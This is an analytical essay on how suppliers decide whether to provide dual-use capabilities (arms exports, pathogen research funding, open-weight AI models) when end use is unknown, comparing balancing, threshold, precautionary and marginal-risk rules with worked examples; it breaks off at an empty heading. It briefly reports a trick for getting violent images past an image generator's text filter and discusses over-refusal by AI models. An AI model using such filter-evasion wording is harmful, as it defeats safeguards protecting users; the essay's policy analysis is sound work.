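# Supplying arms, biological research and AI when the end use cannot be known: how the decision rules compare

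## The supplier's decision and the terms used to describe it

A dual-use capability is a good, service, piece of knowledge or AI model that can be used for both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. Governments license exports of these capabilities, funding agencies pay for research that produces them, and companies sell them or put them online. The supplier, meaning whoever decides whether to provide the capability, often has to choose before anyone can tell how the recipient will use it. Lawyers, scientists and AI researchers have developed different rules for that choice, which can lead to opposite decisions on the same request.

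The UK designs and supplies critical components for the F-35, a combat aircraft that eight partner nations produce and maintain together. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025), a Court of Appeal judgment, UK components go into a shared stock, the Global Spares Pool, which serves both partner nations and customer nations, including Israel. An official who licenses a part for the pool may not know which country's aircraft it will go into.

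A funding agency has a similar problem with pathogens. Suppose a laboratory wants money to study how a virus passes between hosts. The work could help someone make a vaccine, but it could also produce a strain that spreads more easily. Under a policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July, US agencies must look for this outcome, among others, in life sciences proposals. The agency has to decide before the experiment runs, and it cannot control who reads the results once they are published.

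A company that releases an open-weight model makes a single decision for every possible user, because anyone can download the model's parameters, alter them and run them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that nobody can recall the copies, and that a release with few restrictions helps legitimate and malicious users alike.

The official, the agency and the company each choose whether to supply, refuse or, in some cases, supply with conditions. None of them can know the outcome that matters most to that choice when they make it.

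### Dual use, end use and diversion

EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union regulation, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that people can use for both civil and military purposes. The distinction between civil and military suits a laser or a navigation system, but it fits the three cases above rather badly. An F-35 part is military from the start, yet a state may use it lawfully in self-defence, and a pathogen study can end in disaster without any army taking part. The wider definition, which contrasts legitimate ends with seriously harmful ones, covers all three.

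The two kinds of use can be hard to separate. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a machine learning program for discovering drugs, and reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed over 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than known chemical warfare agents such as VX. A supplier could hardly have provided the program for finding drugs without also providing the means to find toxins.

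The *end use* is what the first or any later recipient finally does with the capability, and the *end user* is the person or body that does it. *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle*, by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, warns against treating the two as interchangeable. An approved user can still put the capability to an unapproved use, while someone without approval may do no harm with it. EU exporters applying for a licence must give the authorities information on both. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), a global agreement on conventional weapons, requires an importing state to take measures to provide relevant information when the exporting state requests it, which may include end-use or end-user documents.

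*Preventing Diversion in Conventional Arms Transfers*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that there is no agreed definition of the end user in arms transactions, and that this gap undermines end-user documents and limits later monitoring. In a shared pool of spare parts, for example, the end user could be whoever runs the warehouse or the air force that eventually fits the part.

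*Diversion* means that a supplied item passes to a user, or is put to a use, that the supplier did not approve. This is looser than the definitions arms specialists use. The Arms Trade Treaty requires states to take measures against diversion but does not formally define it. *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a description drawn from existing law and practice, in which someone reroutes or appropriates arms, contrary to national or international law, in a way that may change who controls or owns them. This can happen at any point from export to storage to resale, through negligence or by design. A paper for a United Nations expert group (2020) also acknowledges that there is no universal definition. It describes the diversion of ammunition as movement from the legal to the illicit realm, to an unauthorised end user or for an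 unlawful end use.

Both versions depend on a breach of law. That works for arms, because a licence usually records who may have what. It works less well for a scientific result or a model, which can reach a dangerous person without anyone breaking a rule, and this is why the looser sense is needed. Harm can also occur without diversion, since a company that posts a model for anyone to use for any purpose has approved every user in advance.

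### What the supplier does not know

"Not knowing the end use" can describe at least three different situations, and much of the disagreement about supply arises because people have different ones in mind.

In the mildest case, which economists call a decision under *risk*, the supplier knows how often recipients misuse the capability but not which of them will. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, compares this to roulette, where a player knows that the ball has a 1 in 37 chance of landing on number 5. He also describes a patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million physiologically similar people. Her own true chance may be unknowable, but it is reasonable for her to act as if it were 99%. A chemical company with decades of sales records might treat a new customer the same way.

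More often the supplier knows the misuse rate only within a wide range. Stefánsson's example is a bet on a football match, where the bettor may know that a hot-headed midfielder has received a red card in 10% of his games but not what mood he is in today. This is a decision under *uncertainty*, and the decision-maker can sometimes express that uncertainty as an interval, such as a chance of misuse between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Suppliers of new capabilities are usually in this position because the record is short and misusers have reason to hide.

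According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), almost all decisions are, strictly speaking, made "under uncertainty", because nobody knows the probabilities for certain outside textbook cases such as dice and coins. A supplier who treats a decision as one "under risk", as if the probabilities were known, is choosing a simplification that may be very useful but can also be a bad choice.

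Finally, the supplier may not have thought of some harms at all, which decision theorists call *unawareness*. Stefánsson gives the example of solar geo-engineering, where some important outcomes have plausibly not occurred to anyone yet, and he expects the same of new technologies generally. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about AI models, whose uses and misuses can be hard to foresee even for a developer who tests before release. Car airbags are a modest historical example. Before airbags were introduced widely around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many body weights, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. Airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and the engineers reduced the injuries only by studying real accidents.

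The remedies also differ. If the rate is known, information about individual recipients helps. If the rate is uncertain, the supplier can study recipients as a group or begin with a small number of them. Neither kind of study helps with harms that nobody has identified, and about all a supplier can do is keep the ability to notice trouble and reverse course. Airbag makers had that ability, but a company that has released a model's parameters has mostly given it up.

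### A worked example

In the simplest condition, the supplier knows the rate of misuse but not which individuals will misuse the capability, so the arithmetic can be exact. Suppose a supplier receives 1,000 requests for the same capability and cannot tell them apart.

- The chance that any one recipient misuses the capability is p = 1 in 1,000.
- A legitimate use produces a benefit of B = 1.
- A misuse produces a harm of H = 2,000.

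The units are arbitrary. What matters is the ratio: one misuse does as much damage as 2,000 legitimate uses do good.

The usual way to combine such figures is by *expected value*. The supplier multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For a single request this gives:

expected benefit = (1 − p) × B = 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

expected harm = p × H = 0.001 × 2,000 = 2.0

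The expected harm is about twice the expected benefit, so a supplier who goes by expected value refuses. Supplying the whole batch would lead to an expected 999 legitimate uses and one misuse, for a net result of 999 − 2,000 = −1,001, whereas refusing everybody gives zero.

The *break-even probability* is the chance of misuse at which expected harm equals expected benefit. Call it p*. Then:

(1 − p*) × B = p* × H

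B = p* × (B + H)

p* = B / (B + H) = 1 / 2,001, or about 0.05%

The supplier should refuse if the chance of misuse is above that figure and agree if it is below. The actual chance of 0.1% is roughly double the limit, though most people would call both numbers tiny. When H is much larger than B, the formula is close to B/H, so a harm ten times worse makes the acceptable chance of misuse about ten times smaller.

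Anderljung and Hazell's Value Ratio, proposed for AI policy, amounts to the same test. It is the ratio of misuses to uses, multiplied by the ratio of the average harm of a misuse to the average benefit of a use. In the example, this is (1/999) × (2,000/1), or about 2.0. A Value Ratio of 1 corresponds to the break-even probability.

The answer is quite sensitive to H, the number people are least likely to agree on. With p fixed at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm of supplying exceeds the expected benefit once H is above 999. Two officials could accept the same evidence about recipients and still reach opposite decisions, because one thinks a misuse cancels out the benefit of 900 good uses and the other thinks 2,000. Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as a harmful consequence is "value-laden", and it remains so when H is given a number.

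Suppose the misuse rate is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The expected harm per request then ranges from 0.2, where the supplier should agree, to 20, where it should refuse. The supplier can decide by assigning its own probabilities to the possible rates. If it thinks the two ends equally likely and ignores the middle, the average chance of misuse is 0.505% and the expected harm is 10.1, about ten times the benefit. Almost all of that harm comes from the high end of the range. An expected-value supplier can therefore look very cautious under uncertainty without holding any special principle of caution.

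Still, the even split between the two ends is arbitrary, and another supplier could choose a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice on which this kind of calculation rests. Unlisted harms are a worse problem. They have neither a p nor an H, so the sum leaves them out, which has the same effect as setting them to zero.

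Another of the four challenges is risk aversion, which here means a person's attitude to disaster. Suppose one gamble carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and another carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first and 0.0005 in the second, so someone who values all lives equally and goes by expected value must prefer the second. Many thoughtful people would still rather avoid the chance of fifty deaths. A supplier who shares that attitude will want a limit stricter than 0.05% when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

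The example also assumes that each recipient uses the capability once, that the total harm is the sum of the individual harms, and that a misuser who is refused the capability does not get it from someone else.

### The two errors and what they cost

A supplier who cannot tell legitimate users from misusers will sometimes supply a misuser and sometimes refuse a legitimate user. For AI models that answer questions, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls the first mistake under-refusal and the second over-refusal. Its test question is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is an ordinary question for a vaccine researcher, but somebody who wants a virus to escape immunity could ask it in the same words and find the answer useful.

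In statistics, a false positive, or type I error, means concluding that something is there when it is not, and a false negative, or type II error, means missing something that is there. Refusing a legitimate user is a false positive for misuse. Scientists generally treat false positives as more serious because they want to keep unproven claims out of the body of knowledge. In practical decisions, a false negative can be worse. If engineers are unsure whether an aeroplane engine has a serious defect, delaying the flight and finding the engine sound is better than taking off with a faulty one.

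In the worked example, supplying a misuser causes a loss of 2,000 and refusing a legitimate user causes a loss of 1. The break-even probability of misuse is therefore very low, so supplying every applicant makes sense only if there are at least 2,000 legitimate users for every misuser. A refusal is also often easier to reverse, because the applicant can come back with better evidence, whereas a supplier may be unable to take back a published method or a downloaded model. Finally, a refusal harms the applicant and the people the applicant would have helped, while a misuse may harm strangers who had no say in the transfer.

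Refusals can cause significant losses. Anderljung and Hazell observe that nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders good uses, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and that the losses can spread beyond the person refused. For instance, if academics lose access to advanced AI models, society gets worse at finding flaws in those models. Commey adds that withholding a model can hold back defenders, sometimes for longer than it holds back a well-funded attacker. A careful supplier counts such effects in B. In the example, if each legitimate use were worth 3 instead of 1, the expected benefit would be 2.997 against an expected harm of 2.0, and the supplier should say yes.

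Much also depends on whether the supplier can tell legitimate users from misusers, at least roughly. With perfect knowledge it would serve the 999 legitimate users, refuse the one misuser and gain 999, whereas refusing everybody gains nothing. An imperfect check can still achieve much of that gain. If it catches nine in ten misusers and wrongly turns away one in ten legitimate users, the supplier expects about 899 units of benefit and 200 of harm, a net gain of 699. Anderljung and Hazell account for this by multiplying the Value Ratio by a second ratio for how well a restriction is targeted, which includes the chance of catching a misuse divided by the chance of blocking a legitimate use. With this check the product is about 18, because the check prevents 1,800 units of expected harm and loses 100 of expected benefit.

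Real screens can be much cruder. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They also describe how a user could get violent images past a text filter by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. As in these examples, filtering by topic tends to block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that banning the whole subject of computer security is too simple a policy, because the same AI assistant can support both benign work and misuse.

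### Four rules and four questions

Four rules for the supplier's decision recur across arms exports, biological research and AI.

- Balancing rule: refuse when the expected harm of supplying outweighs the expected benefit.
- Threshold rule: refuse when the risk of a named harm passes a fixed level, whatever the benefit.
- Precautionary rule: restrict supply while serious danger remains possible, so that uncertainty counts against supplying.
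- Marginal-risk rule: judge supply only by the harm it adds to what would happen without it.

The balancing rule is one reading of the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids a state to authorise an export if it finds an "overriding risk" of certain harms. A threshold appears in the British export decision that the High Court judges Males and Steyn reviewed in 2025. The government had suspended licences over a "clear risk" of serious violations of international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that limit conduct in war. The precautionary rule is stricter than the precautionary principle in treaties and European legislation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal principle is that authorities may, and often should, act against a danger to health or the environment that they have scientific reason to suspect but cannot yet prove. For open-weight AI, Commey takes the marginal-risk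 idea from Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that the risk of an open model has to be measured against the risk from its substitutes.

The word "risk" obscures part of the difference between these rules, because it can mean either the probability of a harm or that probability multiplied by the harm's severity. In the worked example, the risk per request is 0.1% in the first sense and 2.0 in the second. A fixed limit on probability and a comparison of expected values therefore test different quantities, even when lawyers call both "risk".

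The supplier also needs different information for each rule. Balancing uses all three numbers, p, B and H, while a threshold does not use B. Precaution depends on how well the supplier knows p and whether its list of harms is complete. The marginal-risk rule depends on the *counterfactual availability* of the capability, which the example leaves out. This is the chance that a refused recipient would get an adequate equivalent elsewhere.

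Four questions show where the rules conflict. The first is whether benefits may offset a clear risk, which the balancing rule allows and the threshold rule does not. The second is what the supplier must know about the recipient's intent. It might need evidence against this particular recipient, or the misuse rate among similar recipients might be enough. The third is how to add up the risk from many small transfers. A 0.1% chance of misuse looks negligible for one request, but over a thousand requests it comes to one expected misuse. A supplier with a *general licence*, a single authorisation that covers many transfers without a separate decision on each, may never look at the requests one at a time. The fourth is whether supply is justified when the recipient could go to another supplier.

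## Overriding risk in the Arms Trade Treaty

Whether the Arms Trade Treaty contains a balancing rule depends largely on the word "overriding" in Article 7, and governments that have joined the treaty disagree about what it means. The treaty entered into force in December 2014. The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status record lists 118 parties and reproduces the declarations that states made on joining. A licensing official considers whether a risk is "overriding" only after several earlier steps.

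### From prohibition to refusal

The official starts with Article 6, which contains three absolute prohibitions that apply whatever the benefits of the export. The first covers transfers that would breach a binding measure of the UN Security Council, such as an arms embargo. The second covers transfers that would breach another international agreement the state has joined, such as the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. The third applies if the state knows at the time of authorisation that the recipient would use the arms in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, though states disagree about how much knowledge this takes. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), a draft for the treaty's member states, explains that the official must halt the export if any of these prohibitions applies.

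If Article 6 does not rule out the export, the official assesses under Article 7 the potential that the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security". The official also assesses whether someone could use them to commit or "facilitate" serious breaches of IHL or of human rights law, as well as offences under the terrorism and organised crime conventions that the exporting state has joined. The assessment also takes into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children.

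The word "facilitate" widens the assessment considerably, because it covers arms that contribute to a violation even if they are never fired. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* (Vestner, 2019), a survey of how states apply the two articles, gives the example of small arms that a force uses to round people up before torturing them.

According to the ATT Working Group's guide, most governments consider both the recipient country's general record and the particular weapon, end user and anticipated use. Decisions commonly take sixty to ninety days, and sensitive ones six months or more. Civil servants usually assess the risk, and a minister or a committee of ministries often makes the final decision.

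Before refusing, the official must consider whether anything could reduce the risks. The treaty mentions confidence-building measures and programmes that the exporter and importer develop together. But Beijer (2021) explains in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* that the state decides on a licence at one moment, whereas such measures may take years to work and may not last. A certificate can prove that the arms arrived, but it gives no long-term assurance that the recipient will keep them. Vestner found that end-user certificates were a common safeguard, but that only a few states checked on weapons after delivery.

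In the last step, the state must refuse the export if the official still finds an "overriding risk of any of the negative consequences in paragraph 1". The refusal clause does not specify what the risk has to override. The obvious candidate is a contribution to peace and security, the only good consequence in paragraph 1, but the clause does not mention it.

### The negotiations of 2012 and 2013

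UN member states tried to conclude the treaty at a conference in New York in July 2012. Acheson (2012), in *Rule of law or rule of "interests"?*, reported a fight on 19 July over whether a finding of "substantial risk" should automatically lead to refusal. The next day 74 governments jointly asked for a treaty that would prevent authorisation in such cases. According to ATT Monitor (2012), a bulletin campaigners published during the talks, the governments' list of harms included serious violations of international law, the worsening of existing conflicts and diversion.

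The full draft that the conference president submitted on 26 July contained the word "overriding". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that a state could approve a transfer despite a risk of serious violations if that risk did not "override" considerations of peace and security and the available mitigation. The conference ended the next day without a treaty. Oxfam's *Finishing the job* attributes this to the United States, which blocked consensus by asking for more time.

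When talks resumed in March 2013, the United States defended the word "overriding". Its delegation argued that arms transfers sometimes contribute to peace and security, so the risk of violations has to be high enough to override those benefits. Liechtenstein replied that risk assessment is about probability, which the word "substantial" describes. Under "overriding", it argued, a state could find a 90% likelihood that the weapons would be used to commit crimes and still export them for the sake of some other, unknown interest. Acheson (2013) reported both arguments for a campaign group in *A meaningful ATT is our "overriding" priority* and sided firmly with Liechtenstein.

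Prizeman (2013), in *Honing in on the indispensables in the second draft text*, reported that the Caribbean, West African and Pacific island groups proposed replacing "overriding" with "substantial", and that the EU proposed "clear risk". Only France, Iran and the United States explicitly asked to keep "overriding".

The word "overriding" stayed in the treaty anyway, and Beijer's account of the negotiations helps explain why. Some exporters treated arms sales as part of foreign policy and wanted to be able to give alliances more weight than other considerations. Exporters with restrictive policies worried that a strong treaty might give importers rights and force exporters to reverse a refusal. Because the conference worked by consensus, cautious governments had more influence than their numbers would suggest. Consensus failed again, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty by resolution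 on 2 April 2013.

### Three readings of the word

Vestner calls the balancing reading the literal one. Under this reading, a state must refuse an export if its negative consequences outweigh its contribution to peace and security, and may approve it otherwise. Beijer agrees that Article 7 lets an exporter weigh the two against each other, and he relies on the article as a whole. There would be little reason to make officials assess a contribution to peace and security if it could never affect the outcome. Opponents of balancing can answer that the contribution still matters because the opposite finding, that the export would undermine peace and security, can lead to refusal.

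Switzerland interprets "overriding" in terms of likelihood. When it ratified the treaty in January 2015, it declared that a state must refuse an export if it determines that any of the listed consequences are "more likely to materialize than not", even after allowing for mitigation. Liechtenstein had made the same declaration a month earlier. Both governments relied on the ordinary meaning of the term in all the treaty's language versions. Those versions are equally authentic, so an argument from the English word alone would not settle the matter.

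On the day the treaty was adopted, New Zealand's representative told the UN General Assembly (2013) that it would interpret an overriding risk "effectively as a substantial risk". Most delegations had wanted the word "substantial". In its formal declaration on ratifying the treaty in 2014, New Zealand accepted a duty to decline any export that it finds to carry "a substantial risk" of one of the harms listed in the article's first paragraph. Canada later wrote a substantial-risk test into its statute. New Zealand attached no number to "substantial", but a risk can be substantial without the harm being more likely than not, so its limit is presumably lower than Switzerland's.

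Three invented exports show how far the readings diverge. The table counts only lives and uses a chance of 25% or more as an illustrative threshold for "substantial". "May approve" means that this part of the treaty does not require refusal, though a state is always free to be stricter.

| | Anti-tank missiles | Armoured vehicles | Artillery rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious violation | 30% | 60% | 2% |
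| Deaths if it happens | 20 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths | 6 | 12 | 100 |
| Expected lives saved | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Balancing | May approve | May approve | Must refuse |
| More likely than not | May approve | Must refuse | May approve |
| Substantial risk | Must refuse | Must refuse | May approve |

Campaigners in 2013 treated "overriding" as the permissive option. It is more permissive for the missiles and the vehicles, where the expected benefit is large, but stricter for the rockets. A massacre with a 2% chance of happening is neither likely nor, on the 25% assumption, substantial, and only the balancing reading takes account of its size. An official could account for size under the "substantial" reading by lowering the probability threshold for more severe harms, but that reintroduces part of the balancing calculation.

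The Swiss test may also allow an export that is more likely than not to cause at least one of the listed harms. It refers to "any" of the listed consequences, which suggests that the official tests each one separately. Suppose an export has a 40% chance of each of the five harms in paragraph 1: undermining peace and security, violating IHL, violating human rights, terrorism and organised crime. It would pass the test for each harm. If the harms were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Real harms tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but it could easily exceed 50%.

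### What governments report

Few states have made formal declarations, so most of the evidence about how governments understand the word "overriding" comes from surveys. The most detailed is Vestner's. In March 2019, when the treaty had 100 parties, he examined all 58 publicly available initial reports, in which states describe how they implement it. He also studied the laws and policies of 20 states and questioned officials, promising not to name their countries.

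Many exporting states have said that they apply "overriding risk" as an absolute threshold, and many national frameworks do forbid exports when there is a "clear", "high" or "substantial" risk of certain harms. But the same frameworks often require officials only to "take into account" or "consider" other harms on the treaty's list, which leaves room for other considerations to outweigh those harms. The EU's common rules on arms exports, for example, treated terrorism and organised crime in this way. Vestner points out that a state which reads "overriding" as an absolute threshold has to apply that threshold to every harm in paragraph 1, so these laws are at best inconsistent with the reading their governments claim to follow.

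National laws also take the benefits of exports into account more openly than the treaty does. Of the 58 states, 27 reported using criteria that Article 7 does not mention. National rules referred to relations with allies, foreign policy and the health of the exporter's own defence industry. Vestner thought that even states without such provisions very likely considered these benefits in practice. His study could not confirm this because it covered rules and officials' answers, not individual licensing decisions.

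The treaty's working group later asked member states how they interpreted "overriding risk", and 20 replied, along with the EU and three non-governmental organisations. Their answers included "substantial risk", "clear risk", "high" potential and a harm that is "very likely" or "more likely than not". Some governments meant a risk that they could not mitigate sufficiently. None of the answers listed in the ATT Working Group's guide mentions balancing risks against benefits, but the guide also describes Article 7 as "weighing several factors" and reports that some states consider their economic and industrial interests when assessing exports. This mismatch is much like the one Vestner had found, although the 20 states that replied are a small and self-selected sample.

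States still had no common standard for assessing risk when the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation returned to the subject in March 2026. The group's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) records that an EU official presented "clear risk" as the EU's threshold and "overriding risk" as the treaty's. EU states had earlier told the group, however, that they understood the two in broadly the same way. Delegations stressed that there is no standardised approach. Some called for more transparency about how states decide, and one proposal was to track whether governments document their decisions.

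### The case for balancing

The best argument for balancing is that weapons can deter an attack or stop one already under way, so refusing to supply them can lead to deaths. Suppose that the anti-tank missiles in the table are for a government facing invasion, and that some of its units have fired on civilian cars. Under the 25% limit the exporter must refuse, which avoids six expected deaths but gives up fifty expected lives saved. The record of those units is a good reason to attach conditions or to supply other units instead. It seems a weaker reason to refuse without considering what would happen to the people in the path of the invasion.

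Beijer gives the example of a transfer that corrects a military imbalance in a volatile region. Many governments already allow for such cases. Vestner found that some states viewed exports more favourably if the weapons were meant for multinational peace operations, and that at least two made exceptions to a ban on exports to conflict zones if the arms would help fight terrorism or serve other significant security interests. Such exceptions are a kind of balancing that the state does in advance for a whole class of exports. The UK government defended its F-35 exports in court on grounds of peace and security.

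Balancing may also be more honest. Beijer observes that older export criteria tended to list only reasons for refusal, although most governments that produce arms also considered reasons for approval. He welcomes the mention of peace and security in Article 7 because it narrows the gap between what the public believes and what officials do. According to Vestner, a state that does not openly weigh benefits may still let them raise the threshold for refusal, by interpreting the harms narrowly. For example, an official who wants to approve the missiles because of their benefit can decide that a 30% risk is not "substantial", without recording the benefit as the reason for approval.

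Even under the balancing reading, Article 6 applies first and prohibits some transfers without any weighing. For example, a government cannot approve a transfer if it knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide.

The most serious objection is that "peace and security" is so vague that an exporter can find a benefit to it in nearly any sale. International law does not define the phrase, and Vestner notes that it could include the national security of either the exporter or the importer. At least two states in his survey banned arms exports unless there was a special foreign or security policy interest, then accepted maintaining a national defence industry as such an interest. Campaigners also objected to the comparison itself. ATT Monitor's *a tale of two treaties* (2013) criticised the text for weighing violations of IHL and human rights against a contribution to peace and security,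 as if respect for those laws did not itself contribute to peace.

A defender of balancing can accept most of this and still keep the method. If abuses by an army make a later war more likely, the calculation should include that harm, and Article 7 already requires officials to assess whether the arms would support or undermine peace. The defender can also restrict which benefits count, including protection from attack but excluding factory jobs in the exporting country. This would be a stricter rule than the one states now follow. The treaty does not list what counts as international, regional, national or human security, and Vestner recommended that states at least set out their own classifications.

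The other main objection is secrecy. Vestner could not determine from laws, policies, questionnaires or interviews how states do the balancing or how much weight they give each factor. This matters because the answer can change completely with the value an official gives the harm, as the worked example in the previous section showed. An outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell whether the government weighed the lives at stake or chose the weights to fit a sale it had already decided to make.

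Vestner found that states rarely specify what "clear" or "high" means or how they measure it, so a government can hide behind a threshold too. But balancing is harder to check. Under a threshold, the argument is mainly about the chance of a violation, and UN inquiries, journalists and human rights groups can all supply evidence on that. Under balancing, a government can accept all this evidence and reply that the benefit was greater, often citing intelligence or diplomatic assessments that nobody else can see. A state that wants the freedom to balance could partly meet this objection by recording which benefit it expected, for whom and by when, and publishing as much of that record as security allows. Others could then at least check later whether the benefit arrived.

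## Clear risk and substantial risk as fixed limits

Negotiators chose "overriding risk" over "substantial risk" and "clear risk" in the 2013 treaty talks, but governments apply both rejected terms as thresholds for refusal under their own export rules.

### The wording in Canada, the EU and the UK

Canada's limit is in the *Export and Import Permits Act* (1985), which Parliament amended in 2018 before Canada joined the Arms Trade Treaty. Section 7.3 lists what the minister must consider before issuing a permit for arms. It closely follows Article 7 of the treaty, except that it includes serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children in the main list of harms.

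Section 7.4 departs from the treaty. The minister must refuse if, after considering available mitigating measures, he or she finds "a substantial risk" that the export "would result in" any of the negative consequences in section 7.3. The minister still considers any contribution to peace and security, but section 7.4 does not provide for weighing it against a substantial risk of, say, torture. The Act does not define "substantial". The French text, which has equal legal force, uses *risque sérieux* ("serious risk"), which does not suggest a percentage either.

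The Council of the European Union last revised the EU's 2008 common rules in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025). Under Criterion Two, a state must deny a licence if there is "a clear risk" that the equipment "might be used to commit or facilitate" internal repression, other serious human rights violations or serious violations of IHL. Other criteria are looser. The test for attacks on another country is a clear risk that the recipient "would use" the equipment aggressively. The effect of an export on a state's own security interests is only a factor the state must take into account, "without prejudice to" the criteria on human rights, IHL and regional peace. This comes close to an explicit rule that a strategic benefit cannot offset a clear risk of abuse.

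The UK kept nearly the same Criterion Two after leaving the EU. HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the government will not grant a licence if it determines that there is a clear risk that the items might be used for internal repression or "a serious violation" of IHL. Criteria Three and Four, on peace and security, instead ask whether there is a clear risk that the items "would, overall, undermine" peace and security. The word "overall" allows officials to weigh an export's stabilising effects against its destabilising ones before deciding whether it has reached the limit. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Department for International Trade's *Written evidence* to a parliamentary committee calls this a more "holistic" assessment. The UK therefore has a fixed limit for abuses and a test much closer to balancing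 for peace and security, and officials may have to apply both to the same shipment.

| Rule | Strength of risk | What the official must foresee | Can benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, section 7.4 | Substantial | The export would result in a listed harm | No |
| EU and UK, Criterion Two | Clear | Someone might use the items for a listed abuse | No |
| UK, Criteria Three and Four | Clear | The items would, overall, undermine peace and security | Yes, if they support peace and security |

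### "Clear risk" and "might be used"

In the EU and UK phrase, "clear" means that the official must be quite sure a risk exists, while "might" means that the misuse needs only a small likelihood. The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), which advises licensing officials, explains that a clear risk that the recipient "might" use the equipment for repression requires less evidence than a clear risk that the recipient *will* do so.

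A British embargo on Hong Kong bans any equipment that "might be used for internal repression", without requiring a clear risk. The two departments told the committee that this goes further than Criterion Two. A ban of this kind could cover almost anything a police force buys. By contrast, *Trade Policy Update* (Trevelyan, 2021), the ministerial statement that introduced the current British criteria, rules out refusing a licence over a "purely theoretical risk". The limit is somewhere between a theoretical possibility and an expectation of abuse, and neither government has defined it numerically.

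Under the EU guide, officials should judge whether there is a clear risk of repression by looking at the recipient's history, present conditions and foreseeable events that could lead to repression, such as an election. A long period without well-publicised repression does not by itself show that there is no clear risk. To assess the risk of violations of international humanitarian law, officials examine the recipient's record, its formal commitments and its ability to control how its forces use the equipment. Isolated violations may not justify refusal, but a pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause serious concern.

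The British decision on Israel in September 2024 relied on this kind of reasoning. *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025) records that ministers concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with IHL in Gaza, and that there was therefore a clear risk. They did not have to predict that a particular item would be used in a particular unlawful strike.

Suppose that, in the two-part test, "might" means at least a 5% chance of misuse, and "clear" means the official is at least 80% sure that the chance is that high.

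- Army A has a long record. Every source points to a 15% chance that it will misuse the shipment, and the official is almost certain of this figure.
- Army B is new and has no record. The official sees a 30% chance that its commanders are brutal, in which case the chance of misuse is 60%, and a 70% chance that they are disciplined and will not misuse the shipment at all.

The risk from Army A is clear, so the official refuses the licence. Army B is more dangerous on average (0.3 × 60% = 18%), but the official grants the licence because they are only 30% sure that it poses any risk, which is not a clear risk. Under this reading, a clear-risk limit can favour recipients about whom little is known. The EU rules reduce this problem to some extent by allowing states to grant licences only on the basis of "reliable prior knowledge of end use". But officials may still not know how an unfamiliar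 army will behave once it has the equipment for its stated purpose.

### The American standard of 2023

For about two years, the United States had a limit that was close to numerical. In February 2023, the Biden administration barred arms transfers if officials found it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions or other serious violations of IHL or human rights law. Army A and Army B would both pass this test easily.

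The standard no longer applies. The Stimson Center's *Policy Void* explains that President Trump rescinded the policy in March 2025 and did not immediately replace it. On 9 April he ordered officials to return to the 2018 policy from his first term, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinstitutes 2018 Arms Trade Policy* (2025). That policy sets a much higher bar for refusal, because the government must actually know, when it authorises a transfer, that the recipient will use the arms for the listed crimes.

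A further order in February 2026 left the 2018 policy in place and gave more weight to commercial aims, according to the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*. The order also set up a group to coordinate checks on how recipients use American weapons. Arms Control Today's *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* says the group's main task appears to be preventing diversion, not finding out whether recipients commit abuses.

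The effect of the 2023 standard is unclear. These policies are presidential directives without legal force, and Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, called the standard "subjective and legally unenforceable". The Stimson Center judged that the policy fell far short of its promises, most of all in American support for Israel's campaigns in Gaza and Lebanon, but thought it might have had more influence on routine decisions that attracted less attention.

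### Canada's limit in practice

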